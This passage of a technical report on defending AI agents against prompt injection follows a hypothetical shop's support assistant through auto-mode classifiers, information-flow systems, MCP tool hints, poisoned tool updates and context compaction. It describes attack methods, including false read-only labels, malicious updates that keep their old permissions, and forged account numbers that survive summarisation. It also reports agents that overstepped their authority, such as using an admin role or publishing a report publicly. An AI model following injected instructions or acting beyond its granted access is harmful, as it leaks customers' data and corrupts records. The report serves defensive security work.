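| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the human reviewer to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level. An employee who had to approve every reply from the shop's assistant might reach 50 requests in a single morning.

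The testers were working on somebody else's code and had nothing at stake, so people working on their own code might be more alert. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in this study, and a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Even so, the gap is so large that neither point makes ordinary approval look like a strong safeguard.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, about as severe as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

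Auto mode's classifier can stop mistakes as well as attacks. At Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the classifier blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another case, the classifier stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

Claude Code's auto mode seems weaker at catching actions that are merely broader than they should be. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones (20%). The account is second-hand, but the pattern is plausible because a command that changes every order on a ticket looks much like one that changes the right order.

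Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run a separate test of prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have leaked sensitive data, committed fraud or phished for passwords.

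| Model and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, no approval or automatic checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

Anthropic writes that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models, but doesn't specify whether each model faced all 720. Each probably did, because the two GPT-5.6 Sol rates match 42 and 137 successes out of 720. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it matches two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode would then have prevented about two attacks, because the models had resisted nearly all of them unaided. The test is therefore good evidence about Claude's training but shows little about what auto mode adds.

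Zero successes also don't mean a zero rate. If attempts are independent, the highest rate p that would still give no successes in n attempts one time in twenty satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For n = 720, p is about 0.42%. The more cautious formula used for NetInjectBench gives 0.53%. At a rate of 0.42%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower, but 720 attempts are too few to show that.

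The ten runs of each scenario weaken the bound further, because repeats of one text are not fully independent. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the 720 runs are worth only

720 ÷ (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

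In practice, repeated attempts help attackers, though less than they would if each attempt were independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, under adaptive attack in programming environments. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

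The choice of attacks matters more than the arithmetic. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested, rather than against auto mode. Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked the classifier directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate fell to 7%, and it also got better at catching attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the rate for ordinary use, because these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

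Later in August, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. According to Willison (2026), Claude noticed the malicious program in a few runs and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. A reader pointed out that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed instructions from the attacker's site. Rehberger's result is therefore consistent with Trajectory Labs' zero, though the shop would suffer the same damage whether or not the attack counts as a classic prompt injection.

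Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic told Rehberger auto mode is a convenience with a best-effort classifier, which cannot be expected to catch a deliberate chain of harmless-looking steps. Anthropic said the real boundary is isolation by the operating system and control of outgoing traffic. Rehberger and Willison recommend the same two measures, so the disagreement is mostly about how much an agent may do outside such a boundary.

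### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode leaves the model few ways to send out private data, though the model may still read an injected instruction, follow it and collect the data. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT reads only cached copies of web pages, may not show images in ordinary answers, and cannot download files for analysis. The setting also turns off agent mode and the research tool that browses many sites, and stops users from giving network access to code that ChatGPT has written in its Canvas editor.

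Ordinary software enforces these limits, so an injection cannot bypass them by persuading the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that, with cached browsing, no live request leaves the company's network. Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter attack on Claude would fail against such a design because his server would receive no requests showing which links the model followed.

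Lockdown Mode does not stop injected instructions from corrupting an answer. They can arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may still cause a wrong response. The invoice that made an email assistant tell its reader to change a supplier's payment details would work just as well in Lockdown Mode, because the reader makes the change. The mode also cannot recognise mistakes that no attacker caused.

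Its effect on tampering depends on the type of account. On personal and small business accounts, it blocks changes made through connected apps if those changes conflict with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators decide which apps and actions to leave on. OpenAI advises them to enable a write action, even in a trusted app, only if they can confirm that an attacker cannot see its effects. That advice would have ruled out the write action in the Supabase case, in which the agent posted secret tokens in a ticket that the attacker could open.

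OpenAI offers the mode to people who handle sensitive data and does not recommend it for everyone. Users lose some features while it is on, but they can switch it off for a single chat. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, so a programmer who turns it on in ChatGPT has not protected the agent that can use the command line.

### Chrome's origin sets

An agent that clicks through websites needs live access to them. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google tries to limit which sites its Gemini agent can combine. For example, a user might ask the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a basket at an online supermarket.

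1. A gating function that never sees web content decides which origins the task needs. An origin is, roughly, one website.
2. The recipe site becomes a read-only origin, and the supermarket becomes a read-writable one, where the agent may also click and type.
3. Chrome withholds content from other origins, including advertisements embedded in the recipe page.
4. If the agent wants to visit a new site, the gate first checks whether the site is relevant. Where the model has written the address itself, a fixed check allows only known, public addresses.
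5. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It sees only a description of the action, so a web page cannot address it directly.
6. The agent tries to get the user's permission before it pays, sends a message or does anything else of consequence.

Hidden text in the recipe might tell the agent to open the user's webmail and copy a message into a form on the attacker's site. The gate should refuse both sites because neither belongs to the task, which makes theft from one site to another much harder. It gives less protection within a single site. If the supermarket publishes customers' reviews, a review containing injected instructions has the same origin as the basket, and the agent could follow them and post the user's address as a review.

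Tampering and mistakes are also possible wherever the agent is allowed to write. The agent could order two kilograms of butter instead of 200 grams, and the Critic might well approve the order because buying butter serves the user's goal. The user's last chance to notice the wrong amount is when they are asked to confirm the payment.

A fixed rule separates the origins, but a model decides which origins belong in each set, so the design is only as reliable as the model's decisions. Google's first version also tracked only the read-writable set. Parker reports no attack success rates, though Google tests the system with automatically generated malicious sites and pays outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach.

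### GitHub's gated writes

GitHub lets programmers run agents automatically on their projects, for example to sort new issues or correct documentation, often with nobody watching. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that such an agent will try to write things it shouldn't. The agent can therefore read the project but not change it. To post a comment or propose a code change, it adds a request to a queue.

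1. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment, and a firewall limits which internet addresses it can reach. Separate containers hold the login keys for GitHub and the language model.
2. The agent finishes its work and shuts down, leaving its requests in the queue.
3. Ordinary software discards any type of change that the project's owner has not allowed, and enforces a cap, such as three proposed code changes per run.
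4. The software then checks the content, removing secrets and, if the owner wishes, web addresses.
5. A separate job, which has permission to write, carries out what remains.

GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the project. The claim is credible because the agent never has permission to do so. The agent could still read a token that a programmer had left in a project file, as happened at PocketOS, but it could use the token to delete a database only if the firewall allowed traffic to the hosting company.

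These checks limit tampering and mistakes to the kinds and amounts of change the owner has allowed, but they don't check whether a change is correct. An incorrect edit to the documentation passes every filter if it contains no secrets or suspicious addresses. The checks also protect only partly against data theft, because software can recognise a login key by its pattern but can't recognise a customer's complaint that the agent has paraphrased.

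How much a person reviews depends on the settings. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configured changes can publish content or merge code automatically unless the owner requires a review. The queue prevents an agent from making a change, checking the result and adjusting it in a single run.

The shop could do the same by having its assistant put replies and changes to customer records in a queue. A separate program would accept only one change per ticket, only to the records of the customer who opened it, and would reject any change to an email address or refund account. An attacker who injected instructions into a ticket could still get their own order marked "returned", but could not change Ben's account.

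### CaMeL and FIDES

Each of these designs restricts where an agent can act. Information-flow systems also track where each piece of data came from, as Denning proposed in 1976. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. As *ToolFence* (2026) describes it, a privileged model in CaMeL reads only the user's words and turns them into a short program. A restricted interpreter runs the program and records the origin of every value. When a step needs something from an untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it and returns it as a structured value.

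Suppose an employee asks an agent to send Ann the delivery date from a courier's message. A model writes a program that reads the message, extracts the date and sends it to Ann. Hidden text in the message can still supply a false date, but it cannot add a step that looks up Ben's address, because the model that wrote the program was not given the message.

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to read three emails and add a meeting to the calendar if one of them requests it.

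1. Software labels the emails as untrusted and stores them in a variable. The planner, the model that chooses tool calls, sees only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, whether there is a meeting request. The answer can only be yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable.
4. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable, and a policy engine checks the labels before the call runs.

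The engine would refuse this call under the strictest policy, because an answer drawn from untrusted emails has influenced the plan. Costa and colleagues suggest allowing the call anyway, since a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an injection. An attacker could still invent a meeting, but could not turn the request into a payment.

"Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control" reports a test of FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The test left out FIDES's restricted yes-or-no answers because few of the tasks needed them. In total, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. Adding the checks to the basic agent also stopped every attack, so the advantage of FIDES over that simpler setup depends on how much work it can still do with the checks on.

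| Ordinary tasks completed | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Full protection reduced the average share of tasks completed across the four environments from 84% to 50%. Part of the loss occurred because the model handled variables poorly. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%, and today's models would probably do better still. The rest of the loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

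The zero also depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, but a shop can't know in advance which fields its attackers will choose. Narisetty and colleagues regard this labeling as the weakest point of the approach. They note that FIDES treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it, and that a stranger's text gets the same trust as the user's own words when the user pastes it in.

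Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL had more difficulty with the false-data attacks that Choi and colleagues devised. Its two-model structure alone let 25.0% of them through. Its normal policies let through 23.1%, because the program dropped the label whenever the quarantined model extracted a value, a bug that Choi and colleagues reported. Only CaMeL's strict setting, which also tracks implicit flows, stopped all the attacks, but the agent then completed less than half as much of its ordinary work.

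Of the designs here, information-flow systems offer the broadest protection against theft and tampering when the labels are correct. They protect much less against mistakes. An employee's request carries a trusted label, so if the agent misreads it and deletes too many emails, no rule blocks the deletion. They also don't prevent harm through text alone. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a malicious email makes the quarantined model write an empty summary, and FIDES delivers it.

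Newer systems try to follow data more precisely. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which tracks untrusted influence through both the model and the surrounding software, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether an untrusted source has influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing methods slow agents down considerably and lack principled rules for deciding when a label can safely be relaxed. Biba had already encountered the problem of relaxing labels in 1977.

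### Open-ended work

AgentDojo makes defenses that fix a plan in advance look better than they are. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 tasks among AgentDojo's 97 that require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. AgentDojo also contains hardly any helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. A defense can therefore score well by ignoring all third-party instructions.

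Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that need both replanning and outside instructions, and combined them with attacks to make 560 cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. Almost all ten defenses they tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Some filters could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, and agents using them completed almost no tasks. According to *DRIFT* (2025), which introduces a rival system and has since been revised, CaMeL completed none of these tasks.

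A support desk agent can handle "Has Ann's parcel shipped?" with a fixed plan, but not "sort out this complaint". The usual remedy for requests of the second kind is to ask a person to approve whatever the rule would block. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this brings back approval fatigue and lets an attacker target the person's judgment. The hardest cases therefore go to human reviewers, and testers in that role caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Reviewers would at least see fewer requests under fixed rules, and the testers did better early in a session.

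When software stops an action and refers it to a human reviewer, the reviewer needs to know why. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, one automatic check referred 14 of the 108 false-data attacks to a person. Only one of the explanations was correct, and the other 13 would have sent the reviewer looking in the wrong place.

### Attacks adapted to the defense

Most results for fixed-rule systems come from tests with attacks that predate the defense. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a stronger attacker, who knows how the defense works, including its prompts and decision rules, and can revise the attack over up to ten rounds. Someone attacking the shop's assistant could easily be in that position, since many defenses are public and submitting tickets is free.

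Defenses that rely on a model to spot or resist malicious text have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Narisetty and colleagues report that adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and that human attackers eventually broke them all. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adapted attacks beat eight defenses more than half the time.

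Fixed-rule systems have faced far fewer attacks adapted to them. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company is building security tools on the same principle, tested one on Progent. Progent checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules. The check is ordinary software, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during the task. The attack targeted that model by presenting the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised.

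| | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking attacks that succeeded | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack attacks that succeeded | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the trial was easy because the agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers wrote only one attack by hand. They suspect the politer wording failed partly because it was less persuasive. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

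The zeros in the office row have a different explanation. In the run that Narisetty and colleagues examined, the user had asked only for a summary of appointments, and the agent read the injected command, ignored it and gave the summary. In the banking and Slack tasks, the agent was already sending money or posting messages, and it carried out the injected action along with the requested one. Results from one small model can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that an agent is easier to misdirect when its task already involves writing or sending data.

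Narisetty and colleagues propose, as the next experiment, an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit. The shop's queue would be vulnerable to such an attack because it accepts a change of order status for the customer who opened the ticket. A customer who convincingly but falsely claims to have returned a coat would be requesting a permitted change.

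## Redoing the threat model when a tool is added or changed

A threat model is a written account of what a system protects, who might attack it, what routes they could use, and what defenses are in place. When the shop's assistant had only read tools, its threat model would have listed private customer data, the outsiders who might want it, and the employee's screen where it might appear. That threat model became outdated when the shop installed send_reply, even though the read tools hadn't changed. Re-scoping means revising a threat model's assets, attackers, routes and ratings after the system's capabilities change.

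### Why reviewing one tool at a time fails

Reviewing a new tool by itself can miss risks that arise when the agent combines it with tools it already has. Suppose one reviewer approves an order lookup tool because it changes nothing. Months later, another approves send_reply after confirming that it emails only the person who opened the ticket and keeps a copy of every message. Each reviewer is right about the tool they reviewed, but the assistant can now look up Ben's orders and email them to a stranger who opened a ticket.

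The maintainers of Model Context Protocol (MCP) wrote in a March 2026 post that the risk of a tool that searches email depends on which other tools the agent has. They cite an attack that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. Users routinely connect tools from several MCP servers in one session, and the developer of one server can't know what else a user has connected. The maintainers therefore treat risk as a property of the session.

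Adding send_reply puts each private store, previously on no theft routes, on two. The shop should therefore raise its rating of the order lookup tool from low to high, even though the tool's code, credential and description haven't changed.

Reviewers can note whether each tool brings in text from outsiders, gives access to private data, changes something or sends something, and then look at what all the tools in a session can do together. This is easier than reviewing every combination, which is impractical because twenty tools form 1,140 possible groups of three, and a twenty-first adds another 190.

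### The four MCP hints

MCP defines a small set of annotations that a server can attach to each tool. The client (the application that connects the model to the servers) can use them to decide, for example, whether to ask the user before calling the tool.

| Hint | What it describes | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | false |
| destructiveHint | Whether a change can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | true |
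| idempotentHint | Whether a client can safely repeat the same call | false |
| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside entities, as opposed to a closed domain | true |

By default, a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. However, many servers have no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

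Even accurate labels can lead a client to make bad decisions. The shop might reasonably label its own tools like this:

| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | idempotentHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | true | – | – | false |
| Order lookup | true | – | – | false |
| send_reply | false | false | false | true |
| update_record | false | true | true | false |

Sending an email only adds something, so send_reply isn't destructive. A client that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would let the assistant email Ben's file to a stranger. The ticket reader uses only the shop's database, so its domain is closed, but strangers wrote the text it returns. The maintainers advise treating whatever counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content. A shop that follows this advice could still overlook strangers' text already stored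 in its database.

The hints are also only statements by whoever wrote the server, so they don't enforce anything. A server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files with it. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The specification addresses this by calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. Hints don't help the model resist prompt injection either. The MCP maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

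Hints are more useful when the same company writes the server and runs the client. The company could, for example, block open-world tools in any session where the agent has opened private data. At the shop, that rule would block send_reply in nearly every session, so the shop would have to make exceptions and decide who approves them.

According to the maintainers, no MCP client lets users filter tools by these labels. The nearest equivalent is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on. It would have prevented the theft in which an agent published private information in a proposed code change, because the agent could not have proposed one. But the mode restricts only GitHub's tools, so an agent that also has a web browser or a command line in the same session can still read a private repository and use them to send its contents out.

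An annotation also applies to a whole tool, so the shop's update_record has the same destructiveHint whether the assistant is correcting a typo in a delivery note or replacing a refund account. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists as an open question whether annotations should be able to change between calls. The shop can avoid the problem by splitting update_record into two tools, one for delivery notes and one for account details, and restricting them separately.

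### A false read-only label

WebMCP is a newer protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visitor's agent. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component, and uses it to add a tool that passes data to the attacker.

In one fixed scenario, researchers gave a malicious tool called audit_logger a false readOnlyHint. GPT-5.4 called it in 60% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash called it in every run, for an average of 87%. No model called the comparison tool, which had no such label. But the comparison tool also had a different name, diagnostic_probe, and the researchers found that a businesslike name alone can lead models to call a tool.

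Two of their other results suggest that the label has a much smaller effect. When audit_logger's description told agents always to call it before sending an email, adding the false label raised the average from 93% to 100%, and the whole increase came from Gemini. In a broader test with four kinds of task, a tool that relied on the false label succeeded in only 6% of runs. The 87% is therefore weak evidence that this label easily fools models. But a client that skips confirmation for every tool labeled read-only will also skip it for falsely labeled tools.

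Lee and colleagues stopped the leaks by restricting which data a third-party tool could receive. Agents still called the malicious tools in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. The experiments used a substitute for Chrome's version of WebMCP, so the attacks may work differently in an ordinary browser.

### Updates that keep old permissions

A tool that was safe when installed can become dangerous later. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They installed a harmless tool and then replaced it with a malicious update that had the same name, description and normal function. In all seven frameworks, the new code ran with the old code's permissions. Some frameworks asked for approval of individual calls, but a user who approves a call to a text-cleaning tool does not learn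 what its code now does.

The attacks succeeded in 97.6% of trials, while the agents completed 95.9% of their ordinary tasks. The attackers' goals were to copy out a fake login, place an unwanted order with a test service, and overwrite a file. The high rate is unsurprising because the malicious code ran as part of the tool's normal work, so the model had no chance to refuse. When the update instead changed the tool's description to include a request for an extra call, about 20% of attacks succeeded. More importantly, none of the frameworks required a new approval when the code changed.

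For the experiment, Kan and colleagues added an automatic code review at installation. It held back the malicious version every time that version arrived as a new tool, but nobody repeated the review for the update. They then tried three ways of checking updates:

- Reviewing the code again stopped 98.3% of malicious updates when the code was readable. When the researchers disguised the code, 85% of attacks succeeded despite the review.
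- Comparing the new file with the old one could not separate good updates from bad. A limit strict enough to block all three malicious updates also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate ones.
- Running the tool in isolation and watching what it did caught all 30 malicious cases and raised no false alarms in 30 harmless ones. It missed a version that stayed inactive in the test environment.

The isolated runs took just under two minutes each and cost less than a cent in model fees. Kan and colleagues consider this expensive for repeated checks, but a team that updates a few tools a month could easily afford it.

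They recommend tying an approval to the exact code the reviewer examined. The software would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does, and require a new review if the hash no longer matched. Since an approved version may still be malicious, they would also restrict what a tool can do while it runs. A hash doesn't help with a tool that runs on a vendor's server, because the shop never receives the code. In that case, the shop can only limit the data and credentials it gives the tool.

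The researchers wrote the tools themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real developers turn malicious. It has happened with ordinary software, where a developer spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor to XZ Utils, a widely used Linux program. A well-intentioned update can also raise the risk, for instance if a programmer at the shop extends update_record to accept refund accounts.

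### When a summary replaces the user's words

Permissions can also widen during a session. Some safeguards, such as Progent, derive a list of what the agent may do from the user's request. But in a long session, the agent's software replaces earlier messages with a model-written summary, a process called compaction.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every case, the software inserted the summary as a user message. A safeguard that looks for the user's latest message will then find the summary, which may include text from documents that the agent has read.

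In one experiment, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice contained. An attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account number as plain information. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent derived its permissions from the summary, they allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). With a stronger model writing the permissions, the rate was 59%. When Progent read only the user's messages, the rate was zero.

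Better summaries would not fully solve this. The summarising models nearly always flagged injected instructions as suspicious, but they rarely flagged a false account number, because it looked like any other account number. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any safeguard that sees only text and not who wrote it:

P(accept a genuine record) − P(accept a forged record) ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It is 0 if no test can tell them apart and 1 if some test can always tell them apart. If an attacker imitates the shop's usual format perfectly, d is 0, and the safeguard must accept forged text as often as genuine text.

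Their remedy is to give the agent the summary and give the safeguard only the user's own messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and keeps word for word. Under this arrangement, no attack succeeded in 40 attacked sessions while the agent read the summary. The remedy doesn't help when the user leaves the decision to a document. If an employee tells the assistant to update Ben's refund details "as the ticket asks", the account number still comes from the ticket, so the shop has to check it with Ben.

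The researchers made Progent derive new permissions for every request, whereas its developers' setup derives them once per session. Fixing the permissions at the start of the session would avoid the problem, but agents then completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent derived new permissions for each request. In October 2026, OpenAI changed the reviewer in Codex to attribute these summaries to the assistant instead of the user.

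### Events that should reopen a threat model

In both studies, the software applied a person's approval to something that person hadn't approved. An organization can guard against this by deciding in advance which changes cancel an earlier approval. The list below is a judgment based on the evidence so far, not a published standard.

| Event | Example in the shop | What may have changed |
|---|---|---|
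| A new tool | The shop installs send_reply | The rating of every read tool in the session |
| A wider credential | The assistant's account gains access to billing | What the existing tools can reach |
| A free-form destination field | send_reply gains a "copy to" field | Who can receive data |
| A tool update | update_record starts to accept refund accounts | How much harm one bad write can do |
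| A looser approval default | A vendor replaces approval requests with automatic checks | Whether anyone sees an action before it happens |

The wider credential is easy to miss because, as at PocketOS, it doesn't show up in the list of tools. Adding a free-form field can also look minor. As long as send_reply accepts only a ticket number, the model can write only to people who have opened tickets. If the tool gains a "copy to" field, a ticket containing injected instructions can make the model write to anyone.

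A vendor can update a tool or loosen an approval default without the shop doing anything, as when auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans. So the shop needs a saved record of each tool's version, description and input fields, each account's permissions, and the approval settings. A simple program can compare the live system with this record every night and report any differences.

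The shop should at least repeat its tests after a change of model or a change in how the software shortens conversations. NetInjectBench showed that a safeguard can work with one model and fail with another.

### What published guidance asks for

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains the most direct instruction to redo a threat model. In provision 3.1.1, the government asks developers and operators to carry out threat modelling whenever they introduce or update "a new setting or configuration option". A new tool would presumably count as a configuration option. It is less clear whether a vendor's update counts if the shop's own settings stay the same, and the provision doesn't specify which parts of the threat model to redo. According to the AI Standards Hub, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contributed to the code, which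 led to a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes in more detail how permissions become outdated. In one scenario, an organisation reviews a purchasing agent's broad permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses those permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. In another, an agent that sorts support tickets keeps relying on authorisation decisions made at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a third-party scheduling component can then use account functions and reach agents that handle billing and refunds.

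The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request, keeping a list of approved tools and versions, and rating each kind of action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. They advise threat modelling when an organisation plans to deploy an agent, and updating risk models as attackers' methods change. But they don't list which changes to an organisation's own agent should lead it to redo the threat model. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out letting an agent change refund accounts.

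David C, writing for the NCSC, cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The shop could apply this to update_record by asking what Ann can already do on the website. If she can change her delivery address but can't mark her order "returned", the assistant shouldn't be able to mark it returned while handling her ticket. David C doesn't discuss when to repeat the analysis.

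The best-known checklist is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December by OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation for software security. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Giskard (2025) reproduces the ten headings, which include tool misuse, privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, memory poisoning and cascading failures. A team can use them to check whether its threat model has left something out. But because the headings are kinds of failure rather than events, a team can't use them to decide when to repeat the check. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* advises starting with threat modelling before deploying an agent.

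NIST plans a series of control overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. In August 2026, its project page still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed uses, so a team adding a tool could not yet consult a finished NIST overlay for agents.

### A procedure for re-scoping

The shop can combine these pieces of advice into one procedure.

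1. List everything available in one session, including tools from other servers, the accounts behind them, and the programs that display the output.
2. For each tool, note who can influence the text it returns, which inputs the model writes, who can observe those inputs, and what the tool can change.
3. Assume that the model obeys the attacker, and work out the worst thing each combination allows.
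4. Follow every field the agent can change to the people and programs that rely on it. Continue until the effects leave the shop, as they do when a payment goes out.
5. Rate each harm by whether the shop could undo it and how long it would take to notice.
6. For each serious harm, choose a safeguard outside the model, and check that the agent can't alter the information the safeguard relies on.
7. Rerun the tests, and record the versions and settings to which the approval applies.

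The third step doesn't require estimating how often attacks succeed, but it makes some unlikely harms look as urgent as common ones. A shop with little time could start with the harms it can't undo.

Some new tools need little review. Suppose the shop adds a currency converter that accepts only an amount and two currency codes and always contacts the same trusted service. The tool brings in hardly any outside text and can send out very little data, so the review might take ten minutes. If the converter also accepted a web address, it would need the full procedure.

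### The support assistant, before and after

The table compares the assistant with only read tools to the same assistant with send_reply and update_record. It assumes that update_record can change refund accounts. The entries for reversibility and time to detection are judgments, not measurements.

| | Read tools only | With send_reply and update_record |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Customer records, order history and staff notes | The same, plus the accuracy of those records, refund money, the shop's reputation as a sender of email, and everyone who relies on the records: customers, the bookkeeper, the warehouse and later sessions |
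| Attackers | People who want private data or want to mislead an employee | The same, plus people who profit from a changed record, such as a refund thief or a customer who wants an order marked "returned" |
| Routes | From a ticket or attachment to the employee's screen | Six theft routes from tickets and attachments, three more from instructions planted in customer records, and at least two corruption routes; more if customers can see fields the assistant edits |
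| Reversibility | Good, because the employee can ignore a bad answer | None for a sent email, good for a changed field, poor for a payment based on that field |
| Time to detection | Usually minutes | Days or weeks for a wrong record; perhaps never for a leak |
| Safeguards | Limits on what the account can read; no images from outside addresses | The same, plus limits on whose record a session can open, a queue for changes, confirmation of new refund accounts, and a log of old values |
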